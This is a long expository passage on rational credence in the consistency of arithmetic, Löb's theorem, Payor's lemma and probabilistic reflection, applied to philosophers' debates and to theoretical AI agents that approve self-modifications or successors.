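The derivation is easiest to follow for Con(T). For each number n, T proves the sentence "if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T, then 0 = 1". If n codes no such proof, T proves this by calculation, and the sentence follows. If n does code one, T proves 0 = 1, and the sentence again follows. This reasoning can be formalised in the weak theory. Now let T′ be T with all these sentences as extra axioms. By Generalisation, T′ commits one to the claim that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T, which is Con(T). By Invariance, T also commits one to Con(T).

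Horsten observes that neither principle adds anything substantial on its own and that the strength comes from combining them. He is not persuaded by the justification for Generalisation, which he regards as itself a weak soundness rule. Generalisation also resembles the Gaifman condition, since both go from all the instances to the general claim. But it is much narrower, because it needs a proof that the instances are all axioms, and so it does not make the agent certain of every arithmetical truth. The 0.99 agent respects Invariance, since it gives probability 1 to the theorems of T however one chooses the axioms. It rejects Generalisation without breaking any law of probability.

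### Entitlement to believe in consistency

Horsten denies that belief in Con(PA) needs an argument. He draws on the philosophers Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright's notion of *entitlement*, a warrant that someone can have without a justification. In Wright's version, one may rely on a presupposition of an inquiry if there is no reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure.

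Horsten imagines a mathematician who believes PA and nothing more, and who comes to believe Con(PA) in three stages.

1. She notices that she accepts induction regardless of which formula it concerns. She concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
2. She asks what would happen if PA proved a contradiction, and sees that her commitment to PA would collapse. She must now either believe that PA is consistent or hold PA more cautiously. If she keeps her full commitment, she is entitled to the belief.
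3. She learns Gödel's coding and recognises Con(PA) as the arithmetical sentence that expresses her new belief.

The mathematician never derives Con(PA) from stronger axioms. One worry is that her method is too easy, since a follower of a guru could notice that he relies on the guru and conclude that the guru is reliable. Horsten, who credits the example to Cieśliński, replies that one is entitled to such a conclusion only if one has good reasons for one's initial beliefs, which the follower lacks. This reply also means that the mathematician's warrant for Con(PA) can be no better than her warrant for the axioms.

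Horsten's conclusion is weaker than Feferman's "ought", because the mathematician may instead retreat at the second stage. Horsten says he knows mathematicians who do this for ZFC. They still work in the theory but accept it with some reservations.

A more practical argument is that anyone who reasons from T must presuppose that T is consistent, because everything follows from a contradiction. Brauer makes two objections. First, some inconsistent theories could serve perfectly well because their proofs of a contradiction are all too long for anyone to reach, a possibility that Rohit Parikh raised in 1971. Relying on T in practice therefore presupposes only that T is n-consistent for lengths n that people might reach. Second, even if a project depends on Con(T), that dependence is not evidence for Con(T).

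### Accepting a theory for limited reasons

The main objection to the thesis comes from Walter Dean, who pointed out in 2015 that people accept theories for particular reasons, and that these reasons may not support anything beyond what the theory proves. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige one to accept anything the theory does not prove.

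One of Brauer's examples is finitism, the view that mathematics should use only finite constructions. William Tait argued that finitist mathematics coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA in which one defines functions by simple step-by-step recursions. Brauer replies that, on Tait's account, the finitist cannot see that the two coincide. She can accept each function as she constructs it, but to endorse the whole theory she would need a general concept of function, which she lacks. The thesis does not apply to her because there is no description of the theory under which she accepts all of it. The reply works, but it restricts the thesis to people who can grasp their own theory as a whole. The 0.99 agent is somewhat like the finitist, since it is certain of each axiom separately.

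Dean's other example is the view of Daniel Isaacson, who holds that the theorems of PA are exactly the arithmetical truths that one can perceive directly from a grasp of the natural numbers. Isaacson does not doubt Con(PA), but he thinks that one can see its truth only by understanding an arithmetical formula as a statement about proofs, and that the concept of proof is not part of the concept of number. Brauer concedes the point for a very clever animal that has mastered PA without the concept of proof. He says that humans have that concept or can learn it, so the thesis still holds for creatures like us.

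Dean also argued that soundness schemas are typically equivalent to principles of *transfinite induction* (induction along orderings longer than 0, 1, 2, …), and that someone who believes PA has no obvious duty to accept these principles. Horsten answers that two principles can be provably equivalent even if one is much easier to justify.

Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, points out that Dean's definition of stability is close to a denial of the thesis, so a theory can hardly both be stable in Dean's sense and satisfy the thesis. He seeks a compromise in which the extra commitments may lie outside the language of T. He builds on Nicolai and Piazza (2019), who hold in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* that anyone who accepts T must also accept a fixed core of basic principles about the truth of its sentences. A theorem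 of Graham Leigh implies that, for theories such as PA, this core yields no new theorems in the original language.

The drawback of this compromise is that the core does not yield Con(PA), since it proves nothing new in the original language. For Nicolai and Piazza, any further commitment depends on one's reasons for accepting T, and in particular on whether one extends induction to formulas that contain new words such as "true". The familiar argument from truth needs this extension, since it uses induction to show that all theorems are true. Someone who believes in induction for every meaningful property can hardly refuse the extension. But someone who accepts induction only for arithmetical formulas can accept the basic laws of truth and still have no proof of Con(PA).

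### The dilemma of arithmetical akrasia

*Epistemic akrasia* is holding a belief while believing that one ought not to hold it. Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, gives the example of a doctor who works out the right dose for a patient and then learns that she has been given a drug that often causes hard-to-notice mistakes. She decides that her belief about the dose is irrational but keeps it.

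Andersen argues that users of PA face a dilemma. They can be agnostic about whether PA is consistent, which he calls extremely odd. Or they can be committed to Con(PA), which goes beyond what their theory proves. If they add Con(PA) as an axiom, the same problem arises for the larger theory. To show how this second option could turn into ordinary epistemic akrasia, he sets out five premises:

1. The agent believes PA, because it is indispensable.
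2. The agent believes Con(PA), because PA's success would otherwise be a miracle.
3. The agent believes that Con(PA) is a logical principle.
4. The agent believes that PA does not prove Con(PA).
5. The agent believes that one may believe a logical principle only if PA proves it.

The agent therefore believes Con(PA) while believing that this is forbidden.

This argument is aimed at people who believe PA is consistent. It does not apply to the 0.99 agent, which does not fully accept premise 2, and Andersen's only objection to such an agent is that its agnosticism would be odd. Premise 1 can mean that the agent accepts the axioms as sentences or that it takes them to be true of the ordinary numbers. Only the second reading leads to premise 2 without further evidence. Premise 4 also depends on premise 2, because PA is consistent if and only if it does not prove Con(PA). A coherent agent that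 is certain of PA and 99 per cent sure of Con(PA) is therefore also 99 per cent sure of premise 4.

Andersen suggests giving up premise 3 or premise 5. Giving up premise 3 does not help much, because one could restate the argument with "arithmetical" in place of "logical". It is better to reject premise 5, which would have the agent hold itself to a standard that it could not meet by switching to a better theory, since no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Andersen proposes the more reasonable ideal that an agent's commitments should match what its whole practice of inquiry can justify.

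He also compares the case with that of intuitionists, who reject the law that every statement is either true or false but sometimes use it to prove results about their own logic. They cannot consistently combine this law with what they officially accept. But if PA is sound, a believer in PA can add Con(PA) without conflict, because PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation.

### What follows from believing that a theory is true

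With probabilities, we can say when doubt about consistency is incoherent. For a coherent agent, as we saw, P(T is true of the ordinary numbers) is at most P(Con(T)). Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that PA is true is therefore incoherent if they are only 99 per cent sure that it is consistent. The same lower bound applies to the whole soundness schema, because all of its sentences hold if T is true.

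The inequality also covers theories about which people are unsure. Brauer's argument is harder to extend to these because, as he acknowledges, moving from certainty to ordinary justification would require a notion of justification so strong that nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. Coherence does not require this. Before Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system, a reader with ordinary powers of reasoning might have been 95 per cent sure that the system was true. That reader should then have been at least 95 per cent sure that it was consistent, even though it was neither true nor consistent.

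Giving the axioms probability 1 as formal sentences does not imply any such bound. The 0.99 agent gives them probability 1, and the inequality implies only that it can be at most 99 per cent sure that PA is true of the ordinary numbers.

Horsten calls it irrational to give maximal credence to each axiom of PA while regarding as possible a scenario in which PA would not hold. That would be irrational, but the 0.99 agent regards no such scenario as possible, since the axioms of PA hold in every model to which it gives weight.

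The charge does succeed against anyone who is certain of PA because it describes the ordinary numbers, which is why most people accept it. They should also be certain of Con(PA). An agent that has only the sentences, with no fixed view about which structure they describe, can coherently doubt Con(PA).

### Doubting one's own rationality

Epistemologists have a parallel debate outside arithmetic. Andersen describes Sophie Horowitz's case of a detective, Sam, who works through the night and correctly concludes from good evidence that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner then points out that nine of Sam's last ten late-night deductions were sloppy. *Steadfast* philosophers think Sam should stay confident both that Lucy did it and that his evidence shows it. *Conciliatory* philosophers think he should become less confident of both. *Level-splitters*, including Timothy Williamson, think he can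 rationally stay confident that Lucy did it while believing that his evidence probably does not support that conclusion.

The 0.99 agent resembles a level-splitter, since it is sure of the axioms but unsure whether they are consistent. But Sam suspects there is a mistake he could find in the morning, whereas the agent expects that nobody could find one.

Those who oppose level-splitting would like a general rule that ties a person's beliefs to their beliefs about what is rational. David Christensen discussed one such rule in 2010 under the name *Rational Reflection*. Write Cr(A) for the ideally rational degree of confidence in A. The rule is

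Cr(A given that Cr(A) = r) = r.

According to Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, many philosophers reject this rule, including Christensen himself, Adam Elga and Williamson. A small example shows the problem. Suppose that a pointer is at the left, middle or right of a dial, and that you can see its position only to within one step. If it is in the middle, you cannot rule out any position, and your rational confidence in "middle" is 1/3. If it is at either end, you can rule out the opposite end, and your rational confidence in "middle" is 1/2. If you then learn that your rational confidence in "middle" was 1/3, you should become certain that the pointer is in the middle, since 1/3 is the rational confidence only there, but the rule would have you stay at 1/3.

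According to Elga, the rule fails because it leaves out what you learn from the fact about rational confidence itself. His replacement requires you, on learning which probability function is the rational one, to adopt that function's probabilities conditional on that same fact. In the example, this gives the right answer, 1.

The case r = 0 is immune to Elga's objection, because new information of this kind cannot raise a probability that is already 0. It leaves a very weak rule, which one can write as

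Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

Under this rule, it is never rational to give any credence to "A is the case, and the rational credence in A is zero". Schechter shows that even this rule leads to a paradox. As with Gödel's sentence G, one can construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0". By the rule, the conjunction of L and "Cr(L) = 0" has credence 0. This conjunction is equivalent to L, so L also has credence 0. But "Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and the rational credence in something we have proved is not 0.

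Schechter's argument needs only simple facts about "and" and about credence in proved sentences. It uses neither reasoning by contradiction nor the law that every sentence is either true or false, which the usual remedies for such paradoxes often restrict. One could accept the contradiction, or deny that L has a rational credence. One could also introduce a hierarchy of notions of credence, each applying only to sentences that do not mention it or any higher one, as Tarski did for truth. Schechter thinks the best option may be to abandon the rule, but notes that this comes close to giving up the search for any principle that forbids epistemic akrasia.

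The counterpart of Rational Reflection for an agent's own probabilities is P(A given that P(A) = r) = r. Horsten reports that this too is inconsistent with a basic theory of probability for sentences that can refer to their own probabilities. So even a fully rational agent cannot always defer to its own probabilities if it can form such sentences.

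## Löb's theorem and an agent that is almost sure of its own reasoning

If T is consistent, it cannot prove its whole soundness schema, because one of the sentences in it is equivalent to Con(T). Löb's theorem also limits which of the others T can prove. Andrew Critch illustrates this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about the prime numbers. Anyone who trusts T will assert that if T proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if T could prove that assertion, it would also prove the hypothesis itself, and T would be unsound if the hypothesis were false.

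The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955: if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. So T can prove only the useless instances of its own soundness schema, which concern sentences that T proves anyway.

### The proof

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent in T to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability. T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

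The proof resembles Curry's paradox, a short argument that seems to prove any claim. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses it to argue that Santa Claus exists. The argument starts from a sentence S that reads "there is a Santa Claus if S is true". Suppose S is true. Then there is a Santa Claus if S is true, and since S is true, there is a Santa Claus. This reasoning shows that there is a Santa Claus if S is true, which is what S states. So S is true, and there is a Santa Claus. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot express "true", but it can express "provable in T", which Löb used instead.

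The proof needs self-reference and the three conditions on □ from Gödel's second theorem: *necessitation* (the step from A to □A), *distribution* (□(A → B) → (□A → □B)) and *introspection* (□A → □□A).

Assume that T proves □A → A, and let S be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □S → A. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □S → □(□S → A), by necessitation and distribution.
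3. □S → (□□S → □A), by distribution again.
4. □S → □A, because introspection gives □S → □□S.
5. □S → A, by the assumption □A → A.
6. S, because line 5 is equivalent to S.
7. □S, by necessitation.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. Then □A → A is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proves □A → A, then T + not-A proves that T does not prove A, which is equivalent to T + not-A being consistent. So T + not-A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

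### An agent that acts only on proofs

In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a later description of this line of research, a set of properties *tiles* if agents that have them will keep them through every self-modification.

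Consider an agent that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The obvious argument that everything the successor does will be safe relies on two premises. The agent can check the first, that the successor will do b only if T proves that b is safe, by reading the successor's program. The second, that b is safe if T proves it, is an instance of the soundness schema, and T can prove such instances only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to examine in advance every action the successor might take, which is the work it wanted to avoid by having a successor.

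Dangerous actions are also a problem. Suppose T proves that b is not safe. To conclude that its successor will never do b, the agent would have to prove that T does not prove "b is safe". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would also establish Con(T), which T cannot prove. The agent therefore knows that b is dangerous but cannot rule out that a successor with the same theory will prove that b is safe.

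Nik Weaver distinguishes two versions of the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). An agent lacks *naturalistic trust* if it cannot rely on another agent in its environment, even when it knows that the other agent reasons correctly in the same system. It lacks *reflective trust* if it cannot rely on itself.

The agent can get around Löb's theorem by giving its successor a weaker theory. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. Feferman's progressions supply such systems. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ together with the uniform soundness schema for Tₖ. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈, and so on down to T₀. The successors of an agent that reasons in T₀ must reason in fragments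 of PA.

Starting with a stronger theory delays the descent to PA but doesn't prevent it. An agent could begin with the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but its first successor must use some particular Tₖ, which leaves only k steps before PA. Each successor can also prove fewer actions safe than the one before it. An agent that intends to improve itself a thousand times would have to plan for its theory to weaken a thousand times.

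Weaver would instead change the rule for acting. The agent may act once it knows that T proves the action safe, even if it does not have the proof. One can extend the rule to accept a proof that T proves that T proves the action safe, and so on. If T is sound, these rules never permit an unsafe action, because anything T proves to be provable is provable and therefore true. The agent can then use a result displayed by a theorem prover it has checked.

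The agent still cannot use the results of a prover that follows the same relaxed rule, unless the prover also reports how many layers of "T proves that" it needed. If the prover reports five, the agent needs six. Without the number, the agent knows only that some number of layers exists, and no case of the rule covers that. This restriction is reasonable because the number gets smaller from each prover to the one it relied on, so the prover at the end of the chain must have proved the result directly. Without the restriction, a result could pass from prover to prover forever, with each accepting it only because the previous one had.

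Limiting the length of proofs does not help much either. For any particular n, T can prove "if A has a proof from T of at most n symbols, then A", because a search either finds such a proof or shows that there is none. But the successor was supposed to take over this search. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if T proves for every k at once that a short enough proof of a statement p(k) implies p(k), then T proves p(k) for all large k.

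Löb's theorem is a problem only for an agent that insists on proof and also wants its successor to find actions that nobody has examined. Engineers routinely prove things about programs, and an agent could prove its successor safe if the successor could choose only from ten actions that the agent had already checked. People also rely on their future judgement without proving anything about it.

### Christiano's 99 per cent question

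In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, Paul Christiano asks whether a little doubt would solve the problem. He imagines an AI that uses a deduction engine to make decisions. To save energy, the AI considers replacing the engine with a program that evaluates statements pseudo-randomly. Suppose the AI must choose between two boxes, and the engine reports that box A holds a nickel and that opening box B is fatal. The engine is worth its energy if box A is better whenever the engine reports that it is. But by Löb's theorem, the engine can prove this only if it already proves that box A is better.

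One reader replied that the engine could deduce that if the AI replaced it with the random program, the AI's choices would usually turn out badly. Christiano was not persuaded. The reader is right that the engine can predict the random program's bad results. But to compare the two options, the engine must also predict whether its own future conclusions will be right, and it has no general proof that they will be.

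Christiano then defines what it would mean for an agent to trust its own probabilities. Let E be the sentence "the agent gives A the probability p". The agent believes itself *exactly calibrated* if, for every A and p,

P(E and A) = p · P(E).

If the agent learned only that it gives A a probability of 0.7, it would expect A with probability 0.7. In general, P(A given that P(A) = p) = p. If E is the statement that P(A) = p, this rule can be written as P(E and A) = p · P(E), which makes sense even if P(E) is 0. For p = 1, the agent is certain that if it is certain of A, then A is true. Christiano thought that Löb's theorem makes this impossible for an agent capable of complicated reasoning, so he asked about an agent that believes itself calibrated only to within 0.01. For that agent, P(E and A) lies between (p − 0.01) · P(E) and (p + 0.01) · P(E).

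In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) prove, from very modest assumptions, the inconsistency that Horsten reported for this rule. Their basic system can refer to its own probabilities and proves that they add up correctly. It also has a rule of necessitation, which allows it to conclude P(A) = 1 once it has proved A. The derivation of a contradiction uses a sentence λ that the system proves equivalent to "P(λ) is below 1", and a second sentence E, which is "P(λ) = 1".

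1. λ and E contradict each other, so P(E and λ) = 0.
2. By exact calibration with p = 1, P(E and λ) = P(E), so P(E) = 0.
3. E is equivalent to the negation of λ, so P(λ) = 1.
4. The system has now proved E, so by necessitation P(E) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

Christiano's tolerance of 0.01 does not prevent this. With p = 1, it requires P(E and λ) to be at least 0.99 · P(E). The left side is still 0, so P(E) is still 0, and steps 3 and 4 still hold. A tolerance of 0.5 would not prevent it either, for the same reason.

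The tolerance fails because it allows for error between the agent's probabilities and the facts, but the contradiction comes from the agent's exact knowledge of its own probabilities. If the agent is slightly unsure what those are, λ causes no contradiction, because λ can have probability 1 while the agent mistakenly believes that λ's probability is slightly lower. The probabilistic reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues relies on a margin of this kind.

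The sentence λ also causes trouble between an agent and its successor. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should defer to their own later probabilities:

P_now(A given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that if an agent follows this rule and its probabilities will not change, it cannot be certain that they will not change. Let λ be equivalent to "P_later(λ) is below 1". By the same steps as before, P_now(λ) = 1, and the agent is certain of this. If it were also certain that its probabilities will not change, it would be certain that P_later(λ) = 1. But it gives "P_later(λ) = 1" probability 0, because it is certain of λ.

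Van Fraassen's rule also has a more ordinary problem. If you expect to take a drug tomorrow that will convince you that you can fly, you should not defer to what you will believe then. An agent that defers to its successor must likewise assume that nothing will go wrong with the successor in the meantime.

### Löb's proof with probabilities

With a margin of uncertainty about its own probabilities, an agent escapes Löb's proof. To see where the proof stops, write D(A) for the agent's doubt 1 − P(A), and replace "the system proves A" with "the agent's doubt about A is small". The three conditions become:

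- *necessitation*: if the system proves A, then it proves D(A) ≤ a, for every a above 0;
- *distribution*: the system proves that if D(A → B) ≤ a and D(A) ≤ b, then D(B) ≤ a + b;
- *introspection with a margin*: the system proves that if D(A) ≤ a, then D("D(A) ≤ a + f") ≤ c, for every f and c above 0.

Distribution holds because B can be false only if A or "A → B" is false, so the agent's doubt about B is at most the sum of its doubts about those two. The number f in the introspection condition is the margin allowed when the agent assesses its own doubt. If its doubt about A is at most 4 per cent, it is almost certain that this doubt is at most 5 per cent, or 4.1 per cent, but it need not be almost certain that the doubt is at most 4 per cent.

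A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be that if the system proves "if D(Q) ≤ a, then Q" for some a below 1, then it proves Q. We can try to prove this for a = 0.10. By self-reference, there is a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if D(L) ≤ 0.05, then Q".

1. L implies "if D(L) ≤ 0.05, then Q". This is a theorem, so the doubt about it is at most 0.03.
2. Suppose that D(L) ≤ 0.04. By distribution, the doubt about "if D(L) ≤ 0.05, then Q" is at most 0.07.
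3. By introspection with a margin of 0.01, the doubt about "D(L) ≤ 0.05" is at most 0.03.
4. By distribution again, D(Q) ≤ 0.10.
5. By the assumption about Q, it follows that Q.

So the system proves "if D(L) ≤ 0.04, then Q". Löb's proof would conclude L at this point, but L is the stronger claim that Q follows even if the doubt about L is as high as 0.05. If D(L) is 0.045, the five steps don't apply, and the proof stops. A smaller margin narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since D(L) might be exactly 0.05.

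The proof would succeed if there were no margin. We could start from D(L) ≤ 0.05, replace the two doubts of 0.03 with doubts of 0.025, and again reach D(Q) ≤ 0.10. The system would then have proved L, so it would prove D(L) ≤ 0.05 by necessitation, and Q would follow.

A failed proof does not show that the statement is false, since there might be another proof. But the statement has a simple counterexample, provided that the system also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The system proves that 0 is not 1. By necessitation, it proves that "0 is not 1" has a probability of at least 0.999, so 0 = 1 has a probability of at most 0.001. It has therefore refuted "D(0 = 1) ≤ 0.10". Since anything follows from a false assumption, it also proves

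if D(0 = 1) ≤ 0.10, then 0 = 1.

If the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would prove 0 = 1. The same argument works for every a below 1, replacing 0.001 with a smaller number if necessary. So the probabilistic version fails for every consistent system of this kind.

The argument fails at the addition rule if we replace probability with provability. By that rule, an agent that gives "0 is not 1" a probability near 1 must give 0 = 1 a probability near 0, and it can prove this about itself. A theory that proves "0 is not 1" might also prove 0 = 1, and it could rule that out only by proving its own consistency. An agent can therefore prove that it will never be confident of a contradiction, even though it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent.

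The counterexample also shows why the margin cannot be zero. Without a margin, Löb's proof would work for 0 = 1, and the system would be inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues similarly show that adding an axiom about certainty, "if P(A) = 1, then P('P(A) = 1') = 1", to their basic system leads to a contradiction. They apply the axiom to the sentence λ and show that the system proves λ and then refutes it.

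One extreme case remains open under the weakened conditions, namely whether a system that proves "if P(A) is above 0, then A" must also prove A. The counterexample does not settle this, because the system proves that P(0 = 1) is below 0.001, below 0.0001 and so on, but not that it is exactly 0. (In Cieśliński and colleagues' system the answer is no, since necessitation there gives a probability of exactly 1.) Even if the answer is yes under the weakened conditions, a cautious agent has little reason to worry. It wants to trust sentences to which it gives a high probability, and it would be unreasonable to treat every sentence with a positive probability as true. If the agent knows its probabilities only approximately, almost any sentence might have a probability slightly above 0, so proving "if P(A) is above 0, then A" is already close to proving A.

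### Payor's lemma

*Payor's lemma* is a relative of Löb's theorem that does have a probabilistic version. Its ordinary form states that if T proves □(□A → A) → A, then T proves A. In *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, Abram Demski calls □A "belief" in A and □A → A "reliability" about A. "Trust" is then □(□A → A), the belief that one is reliable about A. By Löb's theorem, trust about A implies belief in A. The converse is trivial, so for provability the two are equivalent.

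Demski points out that, with probabilities, trusting one's own opinion of A differs from believing A. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.001 can be very sure that this opinion is accurate without believing A.

His *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* defines belief by a fixed threshold. Let B(A) mean that P(A) is above 0.99. Löb's proof uses distribution, the step from B(A → C) and B(A) to B(C). With this threshold, those premises guarantee only that P(C) is above 0.98. The proof of Payor's lemma, which assumes that the system proves B(B(A) → A) → A, avoids this loss.

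1. A implies B(A) → A by logic alone, so B(A) → A is at least as probable as A.
2. B(A) therefore implies B(B(A) → A), which implies A by assumption. So the system proves B(A) → A.
3. Whatever the system proves has probability 1, so the system also proves B(B(A) → A).
4. By the assumption again, it proves A.

The lemma is useful when an agent's trust can help make A true. Suppose several programs each cooperate if they are confident that confidence in cooperation would be justified. The assumption then holds for the sentence "everyone cooperates", and the lemma shows that they all cooperate. A mathematician's trust in her own proofs doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the lemma gives her no new way to rely on them.

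Demski listed four rules for probability but was unsure whether they are consistent once the system can refer to its own probabilities. Under these rules, provable sentences get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, a sentence is never more probable than one it provably implies, and P(A) + P(C) = P(A and C) + P(A or C). The basic system of Cieśliński and colleagues contains all four rules and has an interpretation in the ordinary numbers, so the rules are consistent. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

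Yudhister Kumar argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the lemma also holds in the 2013 logic of Christiano and his colleagues. He treats "the agent is certain of A" and "the theory proves A" as interchangeable. A reader objected that they are not equivalent in that logic, where λ has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note asking people not to take his framing literally. The objection matters for self-trust in general because an agent may trust its proofs without being entitled to trust all its certainties.

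### Trust in a theory and trust in all one's certainties

If T is sound, an agent can trust it completely. T together with its soundness schema is then also sound, so some coherent assignment gives probability 1 to all of these sentences. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it limits what T proves, and the agent is also certain of sentences that T does not prove, such as Con(T).

Suppose a program can list all the sentences of arithmetic to which a coherent agent gives probability 1, and the axioms of PA are among them. Then the agent cannot completely trust all these certainties. Let U be the theory with the listed sentences as its axioms. The agent is certain of whatever follows from its certainties, so U proves exactly the sentences on the list. To trust them all completely, the agent would have to be certain of "if U proves A, then A" for every sentence A. U would then prove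 all these conditionals, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every A, including 0 = 1. This is impossible because a coherent agent gives 0 = 1 probability 0.

If the agent becomes certain of the soundness schema for U, its certainties grow to a larger theory that it does not yet completely trust. The argument does not apply to an agent whose certainties no program can list, but such an agent may not be able to state that it trusts them. For example, the agent that satisfies the Gaifman condition is certain of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula expresses "the agent is certain of A". Adding a symbol for the agent's probabilities to the language makes this expressible, but also makes it possible to construct λ.

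Cieśliński and colleagues show that even a weaker statement leads to inconsistency. Their basic system gives probability 1 to everything it proves, because necessitation is one of its rules. Yet no consistent extension of it can prove, for every A, that if the extension proves A, then P(A) = 1. The case where A is 0 = 1 is enough to show this. The extension proves P(0 = 1) = 0, so it could infer that it does not prove 0 = 1, and it would then have proved its own consistency.

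*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same error in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models of agents use in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. Logics of knowledge such as S4 and S5 have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and necessitation makes the agent know this axiom. The logic of belief KD45 assumes only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but that is enough to cause the inconsistency, by the argument that derives Gödel's second theorem as a case of Löb's. The paper weakens the axioms to avoid this.

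A coherent agent can, however, be 99 per cent sure that everything it is certain of is true. Assume that U is sound, and mix two assignments as we did for Con(T). Let P₁ give probability 1 to U and its uniform soundness schema, and let P₂ give probability 1 only to the theorems of U. To construct P₂, list the sentences consistent with U, for each one choose a completion of U that contains it, and give all of these completions positive weight. The mixture 0.99P₁ + 0.01P₂ then gives probability 1 to exactly the theorems of U, and at least 0.99 to the whole soundness schema for U.

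Any number below 1 works in place of 0.99. The agent is certain of "if U proves A, then A" only when U already proves A, as Löb's theorem requires, but it is nearly certain of every other instance. If it approves any successor that is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe, it can approve one that acts only on proofs from U. The agent does not meet Christiano's stricter demand that it also trust its intermediate probabilities, and no program can compute the mixture.

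An agent might also trust itself without believing such implications. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that revises its estimate of a quantity X as it receives new arguments. Suppose it receives a proof that some argument for a large X exists, but not the argument itself. If the estimator trusts itself, it should already raise its estimate. It need not give a high probability to "if such an argument exists, then X is large", because further arguments may outweigh that one. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to this kind of trust, but that is a conjecture about a procedure that nobody had constructed when the paper appeared.

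### How doubt adds up over a hundred successors

Suppose an agent starts a chain of successors and is 99 per cent sure of each one. Its confidence in the whole chain depends on how much its doubts about the successors overlap, as with doubts about the axioms of PA.

If the doubts are independent, the probability that the first hundred successors are all sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The probability that every successor so far is sound drops below one half at the sixty-ninth. Independent doubts could come from copying errors, or from each successor adopting a new axiom unrelated to the earlier ones.

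If all the successors reason in the same theory T, and the agent doubts only whether T is sound, the probability that all their actions are safe stays at 99 per cent however long the chain is. Suppose each successor acts only on proofs from T and may build further successors that follow the same rule. Then every action in the chain is safe if T is sound. The rule has to let a successor copy itself without proving in T that the copy is safe, because requiring that proof would run into Löb's theorem again.

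In practice an agent is likely to have both kinds of doubt. The last column of the table combines a shared doubt of 1 per cent with an independent doubt of 0.01 per cent about each successor.

| Successors | Independent doubts of 1% | One shared doubt of 1% | Shared 1% and independent 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 89.6% |

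The chain of ever weaker theories also involves only one shared doubt, which is whether PA is true of the ordinary numbers. If it is, then so is its uniform soundness schema, and therefore so is T₁. By the same reasoning T₂ is true, and so on. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that PA is true can be just as sure that all the theories from T₀ to T₁₀ are true.

If an agent has a 1 per cent doubt about each of a hundred successors, it should expect one unsound successor on average, whether or not the doubts are independent. If they are independent, any unsound successors will usually be among many sound ones, which may be able to catch some of the failures. If the doubt concerns a theory they all share, the successors are either all sound or all unsound, and comparing their answers will not reveal the fault. A reader of *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* raised a similar worry that a single reasoner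 who overrates one piece of evidence for a conclusion will probably overrate the next as well, until the evidence seems overwhelming.

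## A probability assignment that describes its own probabilities

An agent that knows its own probabilities only to within a margin avoids both the contradiction from λ and Löb's proof. But the margin has to work for every sentence at once, including sentences constructed to exploit it, so the possibility of such an agent has to be proved. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved it in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The draft came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

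### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem, as Mercier and colleagues state it, is that if a structure M satisfies the axioms of PA, then no arithmetical formula True(x) holds in M for exactly the codes of the sentences that are true in M.

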